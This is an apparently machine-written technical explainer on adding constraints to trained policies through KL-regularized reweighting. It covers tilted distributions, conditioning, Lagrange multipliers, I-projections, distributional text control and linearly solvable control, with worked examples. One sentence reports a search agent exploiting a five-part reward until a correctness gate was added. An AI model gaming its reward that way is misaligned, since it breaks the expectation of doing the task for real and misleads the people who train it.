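# Adding constraints to a trained policy by KL-regularized reweighting, and when retraining is needed

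## Reference policies, the KL penalty and the reweighted policy

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. A robot controller that picks motor commands with some randomness is also a policy, and an image generator, which turns a prompt into one of many possible pictures, can count as one too. KL-regularized reweighting changes how a trained policy behaves. It raises the probability of some behaviours and lowers that of others, while penalizing every departure from the original policy. The original policy is called the reference policy, written π_ref.

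Reweighting is usually considered when a policy mostly works but must now meet one more requirement, such as a chatbot that has to stop giving out home addresses or a robot arm that has to slow down near people. Training again from scratch would be expensive and might damage what the policy already does well, so it makes sense to ask how much can be achieved by changing only the policy's probabilities.

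### Trajectories, scores and nats

A trajectory is the record of situations and actions from start to finish. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) apply this to language models. The situation is the prompt plus every token so far, each action appends one token, and the trajectory stops at an end-of-text marker. The current situation and the chosen token fully determine the next situation, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.09. The mathematics is simplest when we treat the whole response, written y, as a single outcome.

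A score, which most papers call a reward, is a number r(y) for each outcome y. A constraint enters the calculation as a score. Scores may come from a program that checks answers, a model trained on human judgments, or a fixed penalty on every response that breaks a rule.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new policy π has moved from the reference policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) × log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

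The sum runs over all outcomes, so this is the log ratio of the two probabilities, averaged under the new policy. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats. Suppose the reference is a fair coin and the new policy lands heads 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161, which is about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two coins gives 0.51 nats, so the order matters. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

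### The objective and its solution

The person adding the constraint looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = (average score under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL coefficient β is the amount subtracted from the reward for each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe it as fixing how much reward justifies a given distance from the original model. Notation varies between papers, which causes mistakes. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, write η for 1/β, while Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, use the letter β for the inverse of this coefficient.

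Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they cite losses of fluency and diversity in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. They argue that collapse would be a problem even if the score captured human preferences perfectly, because nobody would want a language model that produces only one text.

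With the penalty, a few lines of algebra give the answer. Both terms of J are averages under π, so they combine into one:

J(π) = −β × average under π of log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β))]

The expression under π(y) would be a probability distribution if it added up to one. It adds up to

Z = Σ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

and dividing by Z turns it into a proper policy:

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

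Substituting this back gives

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_β. So π_β is the unique solution, and the maximum value is β log Z. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) work through the same steps for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization*. As Dymetman (2026) points out in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, the argument needs neither calculus nor Lagrange multipliers. It follows from the fact that KL divergence cannot be negative, provided Z is finite, which an upper bound on the score guarantees.

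The solution π_β is the reweighted policy, also called the tilted policy, and Z is the normalizer. Two responses with equal scores keep their original proportions. For example, if the reference policy produces one polite refusal three times as often as another and both score the same, the reweighted policy also produces it three times as often. In this sense, reweighting changes the reference policy as little as possible. Wang and colleagues note that varying β gives the best possible trade-off between score and divergence.

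The normalizer has one value per prompt, and computing it exactly requires summing over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens. So although the closed form is exact, it can't be calculated directly in most language tasks.

### What other policies lose

Since π_β reaches β log Z, the last equation also measures how far any other policy falls short:

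J(π_β) − J(π) = β × KL(π ‖ π_β)

The shortfall identity makes maximizing J equivalent to minimizing a KL divergence between the policy and π_β. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that this also holds within any restricted set of policies. If a network cannot represent π_β exactly, the policy it can represent with the highest J is the one closest to π_β, measured by KL in the same direction as in the identity.

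*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves a multi-step version, in which the shortfall equals the coefficient times the expected sum of the per-step divergences from the optimal policy. The expectation is over trajectories from the policy being evaluated, so each deviation is weighted by how often that policy reaches the state where it occurs.

### A worked example

For example, a reference policy might break a rule in 20% of its responses. If compliant responses score 0 and violations score −3β, the weight on compliance stays at 0.8 and the weight on violation falls to 0.2 × exp(−3), or about 0.00996. The normalizer is the sum of these weights, about 0.80996, so the reweighted policy breaks the rule with probability 0.00996/0.80996, or about 1.2%. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.17 nats.

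The reweighted policy's value of J is −0.211β, of which −0.037β comes from the remaining violations and −0.174β from the KL penalty. The unchanged reference policy has no KL penalty, but its violations bring J to −0.6β, which is 0.389β lower. This matches the identity, since the KL divergence from the reference policy to the reweighted one is 0.389 nats. A policy that never breaks the rule and keeps the original proportions among compliant responses has a KL penalty of 0.223β, so its J is only 0.012β below the optimum.

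Other penalties give these results:

| Penalty for a violation | Violations | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 0 nats |
| 1β | 8.4% | 0.051 nats |
| 3β | 1.2% | 0.174 nats |
| 5β | 0.17% | 0.213 nats |
| 10β | 0.0011% | 0.223 nats |

The optimal policy depends only on the ratio of score to β. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that doubling both leaves the policy unchanged. The table therefore also shows the effect of lowering β while holding the penalty fixed.

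### Very large and very small β

When β is very large, the exponent r(y)/β is close to zero for every response, so the reweighted policy is almost the reference policy. As β approaches zero, probability moves to the highest-scoring responses that the reference policy can produce. Many responses can tie for the top score, for example when the score depends only on whether a response follows a rule. The limit is then the reference policy conditioned on following the rule. Dymetman shows that, of all policies that always follow the rule, this one is closest to the reference policy. When β is exactly zero, the objective no longer favors this policy, because every policy that always follows the rule has the same value, including one that always produces the same acceptable sentence.

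A small β causes a further problem when a policy cannot match the target exactly. Dymetman gives a toy case with five possible responses, three of them valid, and a score of 1 for validity. One candidate policy is valid 93% of the time and keeps the reference policy's proportions among valid responses. Another is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one response. The second achieves a higher KL-regularized objective once β drops below about 0.064. A small β can therefore favour a narrow policy over a varied one for a gain of five percentage points in validity, even though the ideal solution at the same β is varied.

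### Zero stays zero, and possible stays possible

Reweighting multiplies, and this has two consequences that matter for anyone who wants to impose a rule.

If the reference policy gives an outcome probability zero, the reweighted policy does too, whatever the outcome's score. A policy that gave it any positive probability would have infinite KL divergence from the reference policy, and Ji and colleagues observe that its value of J would be minus infinity. Language models rarely assign exactly zero probability to any text, but very small probabilities have much the same effect. A bonus of 3β multiplies the odds of a response by about 20, so a response with a probability of one in a million rises to about 20 in a million. Raising that probability to one half takes a bonus of about 13.8β and a KL divergence of about 6.2 nats. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on training language models with automatic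 answer checkers, treats this as the main weakness of the KL penalty, because rare lines of reasoning that earn a reward gain only in proportion to their initial probability.

Conversely, no finite score penalty removes an outcome that the reference policy allows, because exp(r/β) is positive for any finite score. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives an argument that also covers objectives more general than an average score. If a policy never produces a response that the reference policy allows, shifting a tiny probability ε onto that response lowers the score by an amount at most proportional to ε, but reduces the KL penalty by about βε log(1/ε). Since log(1/ε) grows without limit as ε shrinks, the shift improves the objective when ε is small enough.

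In the table, a penalty of 10β still leaves about 11 violations per million responses. That rate is negligible for a constraint on tone, but a finite penalty alone is not enough for a rule that must never be broken.

### Reading the score back from a tuned policy

The formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β × log[π_β(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

The log-ratio is the log of the tuned policy's probability minus the log of the reference policy's. Multiplied by β, it therefore equals the score for which the tuned policy is optimal, up to a constant for each prompt. In the example, the log-ratio is −2.789 for a violation and +0.211 for compliance. The difference is −3, and multiplying it by β gives the original penalty.

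The constant doesn't matter for most purposes. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two scores have the same optimal policy if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. The constant also cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives the difference in their scores as β times the difference in their log-ratios. Direct Preference Optimization, which tunes a language model on pairs of responses ranked by people, relies on this cancellation because it removes the normalizer, which cannot be computed in practice. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the same relation for image generators.

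Any policy with the same possible outcomes as the reference policy is optimal for some score, namely its own log-ratio times β. The log-ratio is therefore not evidence that training succeeded, or that this implied score matches the one the trainers had in mind. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* notes that the implied score also changes as the policy changes during training. Someone who does not know the trainers' β can recover the implied score only up to scale.

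Randomness in the environment causes a different problem. When an agent's action can lead to several outcomes, as with a web page that may or may not load, the sum of log-ratios along a trajectory no longer equals the total score plus a constant. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) attributes this to the soft values of intermediate states, which measure how well things can still go from there and cancel only when outcomes are certain.

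### One formula, several origins

Several fields reached this result separately. In information theory, Wang and colleagues find the tilted distribution in work by Kullback and Khairat (1966) and Csiszár (1975). In control theory, Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) obtained it for problems where the control cost is a KL divergence. Ziebart (2010) derived it for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for staying random and is the special case where the reference policy gives every action the same probability. According to Dymetman, researchers who tune language models then largely rediscovered it, in reinforcement learning from human feedback and elsewhere. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian updating with the reference policy as the prior. Recent papers therefore credit different sources. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*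 (2026) attributes the solution to a 2018 tutorial by Sergey Levine, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* cites Peters and colleagues (2010).

The formula is widely agreed on, so the open questions concern its use. It gives a policy for any bounded score and any reference policy, even if the score measures the wrong thing or the reference policy almost never satisfies the constraint. For all but very short responses, practitioners also have to approximate the solution, and the approximation may lose the properties that make the exact one attractive. The practical question is when reweighting a trained policy is enough and when the policy has to learn something new.

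## Writing a constraint as a target distribution

People usually state a constraint as a behavior they want rather than as a score. They may want a chatbot never to give out a home address, to swear less, or to offer medical advice in at most 1% of its answers. Each corresponds to a different target distribution, which developers have to choose before they choose a method for approximating it. Korbak and colleagues separate these two choices because a target can leave out part of what people wanted, and a method can approximate even the right target poorly.

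### Prohibitions

A prohibition divides responses into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Let b(y) be 1 for an acceptable response and 0 for any other. If the reference policy complies with probability p, the target is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × b(y) / p

This is ordinary conditional probability. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Responses with a curse word get probability zero, and all the others keep their relative proportions. (Their printed formula has the two values of b the wrong way round.)

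If the original policy complies with probability p, conditioning on compliance makes every acceptable response 1/p times as likely, so its log-ratio is −log p. The KL divergence is the average of these log-ratios, so it is also −log p. This is 0.22 nats for a policy that already complies 80% of the time and 4.6 nats for one that complies 1% of the time.

The target's KL divergence from the original policy has a separate value for each prompt. For a ban on curse words, it might be almost zero on questions about cooking and several nats on a request to imitate an angry sailor. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) required every text from the language model GPT-2 to contain a particular word, such as "US", which appeared in about 7 of every 1,000 of GPT-2's texts, or "amusing", which appeared in about 6 of every 100,000. The targets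 for these two words lie 5.0 and 9.7 nats from GPT-2.

Conditioning has no penalty to tune, and no other quality of a response can outweigh the rule. It works best when a reliable check exists and all violations should be treated alike. It is too strict for a vague rule, because it removes slight breaches as well as flagrant ones. It also removes any good response that the check wrongly flags. If the reference policy never complies on some prompt, p is zero and the target distribution does not exist.

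### Graded penalties

For requirements that come in degrees, such as politeness or length, the person gives each response a score, and the target is the reweighted policy of the previous section. Through the scores, they choose how much KL divergence from the reference policy to accept for a given improvement. The violation rate depends on both this tradeoff and the reference policy. In the earlier example, a penalty of 3β cut violations from 20% to 1.2%, but the same penalty leaves a violation rate of 4.7% if the reference policy violates the rule half the time.

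Penalties are easy to combine with other scores because they add, but a high score on one term can outweigh a violation of another. Suppose β is 1, breaking a rule subtracts 3 points, and a response also earns points for helpfulness. A response that breaks the rule but earns 6 for helpfulness totals 3, while a compliant response that earns 2 totals 2. Reweighting then multiplies the odds of the rule-breaking response against the compliant one by e, about 2.7. A penalty of 5 would reverse this, but a rule-breaking response with a helpfulness score of 8 would again total 3 and be favored. A fixed penalty prevents this only if the helpfulness score has a limited range and the penalty exceeds that range.

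One remedy is to combine both forms in the target π_ref(y) × b(y) × exp(r(y)/β), where r is helpfulness. Helpfulness then affects only the choice among acceptable responses. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar fix for a search agent that learned to exploit the sum of a five-part reward. The fix was a gate that tied the reward to answer correctness. The extra parts had some value, since Verma also reports that training on answer accuracy alone collapsed where training on a multi-part reward did not.

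### Bounds on an average

The constraint "at most 1% of responses do X" limits a rate, so it can't be checked on a single response. Let f(y) be 1 if response y does X and 0 otherwise, so that the average of f over the policy's responses is the rate of X. The target is the policy closest to the reference among those whose average f is at most c, which is 0.01 in this example.

To find it, attach a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each unit by which the average exceeds the bound:

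L(π, λ) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ × (average of f under π − c), with λ ≥ 0

For a fixed λ, the term λc does not depend on the policy. What remains is the problem already solved in the previous section, with β equal to 1 and a score of −λf(y). The policy that minimizes L is therefore

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(−λf(y)) / Z(λ)

where Z(λ) is the normalizer. The average of f falls as λ rises, so one can raise λ from zero until the average equals c.

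No other policy within the bound is closer to the reference. If a policy π meets the bound, its excess is zero or negative, so KL(π ‖ π_ref) is at least L(π, λ). L(π, λ) is in turn at least L(π_λ, λ), because π_λ minimizes L. Since π_λ meets the bound exactly, L(π_λ, λ) equals KL(π_λ ‖ π_ref). If the reference policy already meets the bound, λ is zero and the policy stays the same.

When f is a yes-or-no property, reweighting multiplies the odds of X by exp(−λ), and the multiplier has a simple formula. If the reference rate is q, then

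λ = log[q/(1 − q)] − log[c/(1 − c)]

Reducing a rate from 20% to 1% requires a multiplier of 3.21 and gives a divergence of 0.181 nats, compared with 0.223 nats for a complete ban. A bound is therefore equivalent to a penalty just large enough to meet it. As the bound c approaches zero, the multiplier grows without limit and the target distribution approaches that of a complete ban.

A bound lets the person fix the rate they care about, and the penalty adjusts to the reference policy. But the average rate can meet the bound while some prompts still have a high violation rate. Suppose 90% of prompts lead to a violation in one of every thousand responses, and the other 10% lead to a violation in half of responses. A single bound of 1% across all prompts gives a multiplier of about 2.2, and the risky prompts still produce violations 9.9% of the time. If users later send a larger share of risky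 prompts, the overall rate goes above 1% again. Anyone who needs the bound to hold on every prompt has to solve for a separate multiplier for each one.

### The I-projection

The same construction works for several averages at once. Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, considers convex sets of distributions, in which a mixture of any two members is also a member. The distributions that satisfy a list of average constraints form such a set. The I-projection of the reference onto the set is the member with the smallest KL divergence from the reference. There is at most one, and one always exists if the set contains its own limits and has a member at a finite divergence from the reference.

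If the constraints fix the averages of f₁ to f_k, the projection has the form

Q(y) = constant × π_ref(y) × exp(t₁f₁(y) + … + t_kf_k(y))

with one multiplier t for each constraint. The only exceptions are outcomes that have probability zero under every allowed distribution at a finite divergence from the reference. The projection gives those outcomes probability zero as well. Csiszár reaches this result without Lagrange multipliers, by showing that KL divergence behaves in some ways like a squared distance. In particular, it obeys a version of Pythagoras' theorem. For any distribution P that satisfies the constraints,

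KL(P ‖ π_ref) = KL(P ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ π_ref)

The last term is the divergence from the original policy that the constraints make unavoidable, and KL(P ‖ Q) is the extra, avoidable divergence of a particular policy P. For example, a policy might obey a ban by always giving the same acceptable reply. If that reply has a probability of one in a million under the target Q, the policy diverges by 13.8 nats more than necessary.

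Csiszár also shows that each multiplier is the rate at which the smallest possible divergence changes as the required average changes. With the example's multiplier of 3.21, tightening the bound from 1% to 0.9% raises that divergence by about 0.003 nats. The multipliers are useful when negotiating over several requirements, because a large one shows which requirement is pushing the policy away from its original behavior.

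### Distributional control of text

Khalifa and colleagues applied this geometry to language models. Their method can require all texts to be about sports and half of them to mention a female character. They call the second requirement a distributional constraint because it applies to the whole collection of texts rather than to each text.

An optimizer finds the multipliers using one batch of texts sampled from the reference model. Each text gets a weight of exp(λ·φ), where φ lists its features and λ the trial multipliers. The weighted average of the features estimates their average under the reweighted policy, and the optimizer adjusts λ until this estimate matches the requirement. The model does not have to generate new texts when λ changes. A separate training stage then fits a network to the resulting target distribution.

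One experiment used a version of GPT-2 tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women, and the researchers wanted 50%. By the formula above, the exact target needs a multiplier of 2.53 and lies 0.65 nats from the reference. Equivalently, with the KL penalty in place, a bonus of 2.53β for every biography of a woman would produce an even split. Without the penalty, any bonus would push the best policy to 100%.

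| Requirement | Asked for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, as the only constraint | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four professions at once: science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Scientists only, half of them women: science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

All the rates moved in the right direction, but those that needed to rise a lot fell well short of their goals. Khalifa and colleagues say the main difficulty is training a network to match the target distribution. They also fitted the multipliers loosely, stopping once the squared error fell below 0.01, so a target distribution with just over 40% women would have passed. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that the method can specify behavior than that it can guarantee a rate.

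The researchers also ran 17 experiments with prohibitions, comparing their method with reinforcement learning that used a KL penalty. The KL-penalized method satisfied the constraints slightly more often but produced less varied text. When the text had to have a "very positive" tone, 4,418 of that method's 10,000 samples were the same sentence, a thank-you to supporters of local journalism. The exact solution to the KL-penalized objective would produce varied text, so the repetition came from training.

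Distribution matching means writing down a target distribution and then training a model toward it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a strict special case of this approach (Korbak, 2024, *Aligning language models with human preferences*).

### Solving for the multiplier before training

Developers usually want a model to both improve at its task and satisfy a constraint. A common method alternates between training the model with the current multiplier, which weights the constraint, and adjusting the multiplier according to how the model behaves. This takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids the alternation by finding the multiplier before training the model.

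They maximize a helpfulness score r minus the KL penalty, on condition that the average safety score beats the reference model's by a margin b. Let h(y) be the safety score of a response minus the required average. For a given multiplier λ, the combined score is r + λh, and the best achievable value is β log Z, as in the previous section. Averaged over prompts, this is

D(λ) = average over prompts of β log[average under π_ref of exp((r + λh)/β)]

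D is the dual function. Its slope at λ is the average of h under the corresponding reweighted policy, so the policy meets the safety margin exactly where the slope is zero. D is also convex, so any local minimum is global, and it has only one variable per constraint. Every average in D is over responses from the reference model, so a developer can score one batch of these responses and minimize D without training anything. The developer can then train the constrained policy in one ordinary run with the combined score.

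Huang and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model, using 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They predicted the safety improvement for eight multipliers, trained a model with each, and measured the result.

| Multiplier | Predicted change in safety score | Measured change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
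| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall inside the measured interval, and in the other two cases the model was safer than predicted. The first row shows why guessing a weight is risky. With a multiplier of 0.10, training for helpfulness made the model less safe than it was at the start, even though the score included safety.

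Training took about 15 hours per model on one GPU. The estimate of the multiplier stabilized with about 600 prompts, but with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt it was too large, especially for strict margins. This may be because D depends heavily on rare responses with very high combined scores, which a small sample is likely to miss.

The experiments used only one constraint, although the theory allows several. The model that scored safety during training also produced the measurements in the table, so the match shows that the constraint on the score held, but not that the score tracks real safety. A constraint on an average score also lets very safe answers make up for dangerous ones. Constraining the average of a yes-or-no score for danger would instead limit how often dangerous answers occur.

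Huang and colleagues offer a second version for developers who have human comparisons but no scoring models. It tunes one model for helpfulness and another for safety, then uses their log-ratios as the scores. This version did slightly worse, mainly, the researchers think, because the log-ratios predicted human judgments less reliably than the scoring models did.

### Imposing constraints in turn

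Requirements often arrive one at a time. Imposing each new one on the result of the last may or may not work, depending on the form of the constraints.

Suppose responses can have two desirable properties, A and B, which the reference policy seldom combines, and the person wants each property in 90% of responses. Csiszár and Shields (2004), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, give the rule for a single step. It sets the total probability of a group of outcomes by multiplying each outcome's probability by the desired total and dividing by the current total. If P(A) is currently 0.5, setting it to 0.9 multiplies the probability of every response with A by 0.9/0.5 and that of every response without A by 0.1/0.5.

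| | A and B | A only | B only | Neither | P(A) | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Set P(A) to 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.720 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Set P(B) to 0.9 | 0.623 | 0.097 | 0.277 | 0.003 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Set P(A) again | 0.778 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Set P(B) again | 0.798 | 0.099 | 0.102 | 0.001 | 0.898 | 0.90 |
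| Joint solution | 0.801 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

After the first step, most of the responses with A lack B. The second step cuts the probability of those responses by a factor of more than seven, so P(A) falls back to 0.72. Each step finds the nearest distribution that meets its own constraint, and the second step doesn't enforce the first constraint.

Fixed penalties and bonuses can be applied in any order, because each one multiplies a response's weight by a set factor. Prohibitions can also be applied in any order, as long as some response satisfies all of them. For example, requiring both A and B in every response leaves only the 10% that have both, and the KL divergence from the original policy is 2.3 nats whichever requirement is applied first. Order can matter for bounds, because each bound's factor depends on the current probabilities, which the other bound changes.

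Solving for the two multipliers separately and then applying both also fails. Each property alone needs a bonus of 2.20β to reach 90%, but applying both bonuses, in either order, brings each property to only 76%. The joint solution needs a bonus of 3.47β for each. It lies 1.39 nats from the reference policy, compared with 0.37 nats for either requirement alone, because the reference policy rarely combines A and B.

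You can reach the joint solution by solving for all the multipliers together, as the methods of Khalifa and Huang do, or by repeatedly cycling through the constraints, as in the table. Statisticians have used a version of the cycling procedure since 1940 to adjust tables of counts to known totals. Csiszár proves that the cycle converges to the joint I-projection when the number of outcomes is finite and some distribution satisfies every constraint without using outcomes that the reference policy rules out. If the reference policy never produced A and B together, for example, no such distribution could meet targets for P(A) and P(B) that add up to more than 1, and the cycle would never settle. Csiszár's theorem covers constraints that fix an average exactly. For "at most" and "at least" bounds, solving for the multipliers jointly and keeping each one from going below zero is safer.

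A policy fitted to the old constraints is still useful when a new one is added. Csiszár shows that projecting the reference policy onto the old constraints, and then projecting the result onto the old and new constraints together, gives the same answer as projecting the reference policy directly onto all of them. According to Csiszár and Shields, KL divergence is the only member of a broad family of divergences with this property. Khalifa and colleagues conclude from it that developers can add constraints incrementally, and they expect a model trained for the old constraints to be a good starting point for the new training. The old multipliers generally have to be refitted, although Khalifa and colleagues write that they carry over directly. In the example, the multiplier for A has to rise from 2.20 to 3.47 when B is added.

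On a fixed batch of scored responses, each pass through the constraints is only arithmetic, so a developer can finish the cycle before training anything. Running the same cycle by training the model on each bound in turn would take far more compute, and stopping after one round would leave the first bound unmet.

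## From whole behaviours to single actions

The target distributions in the previous section assign probabilities to complete responses. But a policy chooses one action at a time, and must choose the first before anyone can tell whether the finished response will meet the constraint.

Suppose the reference policy starts with move A half the time and move B the other half, and 90% of its continuations comply with a rule after A, compared with 10% after B. Then 45% of all trajectories start with A and comply, and 5% start with B and comply, for a total of 50%. A prohibition keeps only the compliant trajectories, in their original proportions, so the target policy picks A with probability 0.45/0.50, or 90%.

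A simpler method leaves the first move unchanged and blocks violations only when they come up. This also prevents every violation, but the policy still picks B half the time and must then follow one of the few continuations that comply.

| Method | Picks A | Violations | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | 90% | none | 0.69 nats |
| Block violations as they come up | 50% | none | 1.20 nats |
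| Always pick A, then block violations | 100% | none | 0.80 nats |

Blocking late adds 0.51 nats, which is the KL divergence from an even choice of first move to a 90/10 choice. A filter that deletes a forbidden word when a language model is about to write it has the same fault. By then the model has already written the words leading up to it, so it has to finish the sentence in an unlikely way.

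### The soft value and its recursion

We get the exact rule for a single action by adding up the target probabilities of all the trajectories that start with it. We assume for now that each action fully determines the next situation, as adding a token to a text does. We write r(s,a) for the score for taking action a in situation s, and s′ for the situation that follows.

The soft value V(s) is β times the log of the average of exp(future score/β), taken over the reference policy's continuations from s. Every continuation starts with some action, so the average splits into one term per action:

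exp(V(s)/β) = Σ π_ref(a|s) × exp((r(s,a) + V(s′))/β)

V is zero once the trajectory has ended, so one can start there and work backward. The target probability of an action is its share of this sum:

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × exp((r(s,a) + V(s′))/β) / exp(V(s)/β)

This one-step rule multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(soft value of the result/β), counting any immediate score as part of the result, and then renormalizes. When we multiply these probabilities along a trajectory, the intermediate soft values cancel, leaving the trajectory's reference probability times exp(total score/β), divided by the normalizer Z = exp(V(start)/β). The one-step rule therefore produces exactly the reweighted policy.

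For a prohibition, exp(V/β) is the probability that the reference policy's continuation will comply. In the example, this probability is 0.5 at the start, 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. With a penalty of 3β instead of a prohibition, exp(V/β) is 0.905 after A and 0.145 after B, and the reweighted policy picks A 86% of the time.

The soft value lies between the reference policy's average future score and the best score that policy can reach. It approaches the average as β grows and the best score as β shrinks. For a language model, the soft value is as hard to compute as the normalizer, so the decoding methods in a later section estimate it.

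### Linearly solvable control

Control theorists found the same recursion while looking for control problems that are easy to solve. They usually work with costs instead of scores. The optimal cost-to-go v(x) is the lowest expected total cost from state x onward. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets v(x) equal to the minimum, over actions, of the immediate cost plus the expected cost-to-go of the next state. That minimum makes the equation nonlinear and hard to solve when there are many states.

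In his lecture slides, Todorov (2014), in *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, describes a class of problems in which the minimum can be worked out by hand. The system has passive dynamics p(x′|x), the probabilities of its next state when nobody controls it. The controller may replace them with any probabilities u(x′|x), as long as it gives no probability to a transition that the passive dynamics rule out. Each step costs q(x), for being in state x, plus the KL divergence of u from p. The Bellman equation is then

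v(x) = q(x) + minimum over u of [KL(u ‖ p) + average under u of v(x′)]

The minimization is the KL-penalized problem of the first section, with β equal to 1 and −v(x′) as the score. The best u is therefore proportional to p(x′|x) × exp(−v(x′)), and the minimum is minus the log of the normalizer. Todorov calls z(x) = exp(−v(x)) the desirability of a state. Substituting it and exponentiating both sides gives

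z(x) = exp(−q(x)) × Σ p(x′|x) z(x′)

This is the linear Bellman equation. Exponentiating turns the added cost into a factor and removes the logarithm, so each desirability is a fixed weighted sum of the others. When β = 1, the passive dynamics are the reference policy, −q is the score, and z is exp(V).

A robot in a corridor gives a small example. It occupies one of five positions, numbered 0 to 4, and its reference policy moves left or right with equal probability. Position 0 is a staircase it must never reach, and position 4 is its charging dock. With no other costs, z is 0 at the stairs and 1 at the dock, and in between it is the average of its two neighbors:

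| Position | Desirability z | Probability of moving right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 67% |

The robot can wander back and forth for any number of steps, so we can't work backward from a fixed last step, but we can find the controlled robot's behaviour by solving three linear equations. It always moves away from the stairs when it is next to them and behaves more like the original robot when it is farther away.

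Linear equations take much less computation to solve at scale. In *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, Todorov solved a problem with around 20 million states, from a model of arm movements, in less than two minutes of processor time. Linearity also lets him solve some new problems exactly by combining solutions to old ones, a result used later in discussing how to combine constraints. In *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) used a standard test in which a car has to climb a hill. They report that solving the linear equation was 10 times faster than policy iteration and 100 times faster than value iteration, the two usual methods, and led to equally good control.

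This approach requires a strong assumption about what the controller can do. Dvijotham and Todorov require noise and control to be interchangeable, meaning that anything the controller can bring about could also happen by chance, and vice versa. Ito and Kashima (2022), in *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces*, object that real controllers seldom have this power. For instance, a motor command can shift the average position of a robot arm, but it can't shrink the random disturbance that follows. They prove that, for a common type of system, the assumption amounts to letting the controller see each disturbance before acting.

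In their alternative, all the randomness is in the controller's inputs. The system responds deterministically to each input, and the reference controller draws its inputs at random. A language model writing text has the same structure. The linear equation still holds, and the optimal probability of an input is its reference probability times the desirability of the state it leads to, renormalized.

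### Averaging over paths

Substituting the linear Bellman equation into itself, step after step, gives

z(x) = average over passive trajectories from x of exp(−total state cost)

We can therefore estimate how good a state is by averaging over many runs of the uncontrolled system, without solving any equation. Kappen derived the continuous-time version in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* in 2005. There the average is over continuous paths, which physicists call a path integral. His controller adds a push to a system that also receives random pushes, and the penalty grows with the square of the controller's push. The equation becomes linear if the penalty for pushing in each direction is inversely proportional to the noise in that direction. The constant of proportionality plays the role of β.

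In this setting, the best push is an average of the first random push in each simulated path, weighted by how well the path ended. Kappen also found that delaying a decision can be best. When a particle has to pass through one of two narrow slits, the optimal controller first steers it toward the middle, since noise may carry it to either slit without any control effort. The controller steers toward one slit only when time is short.

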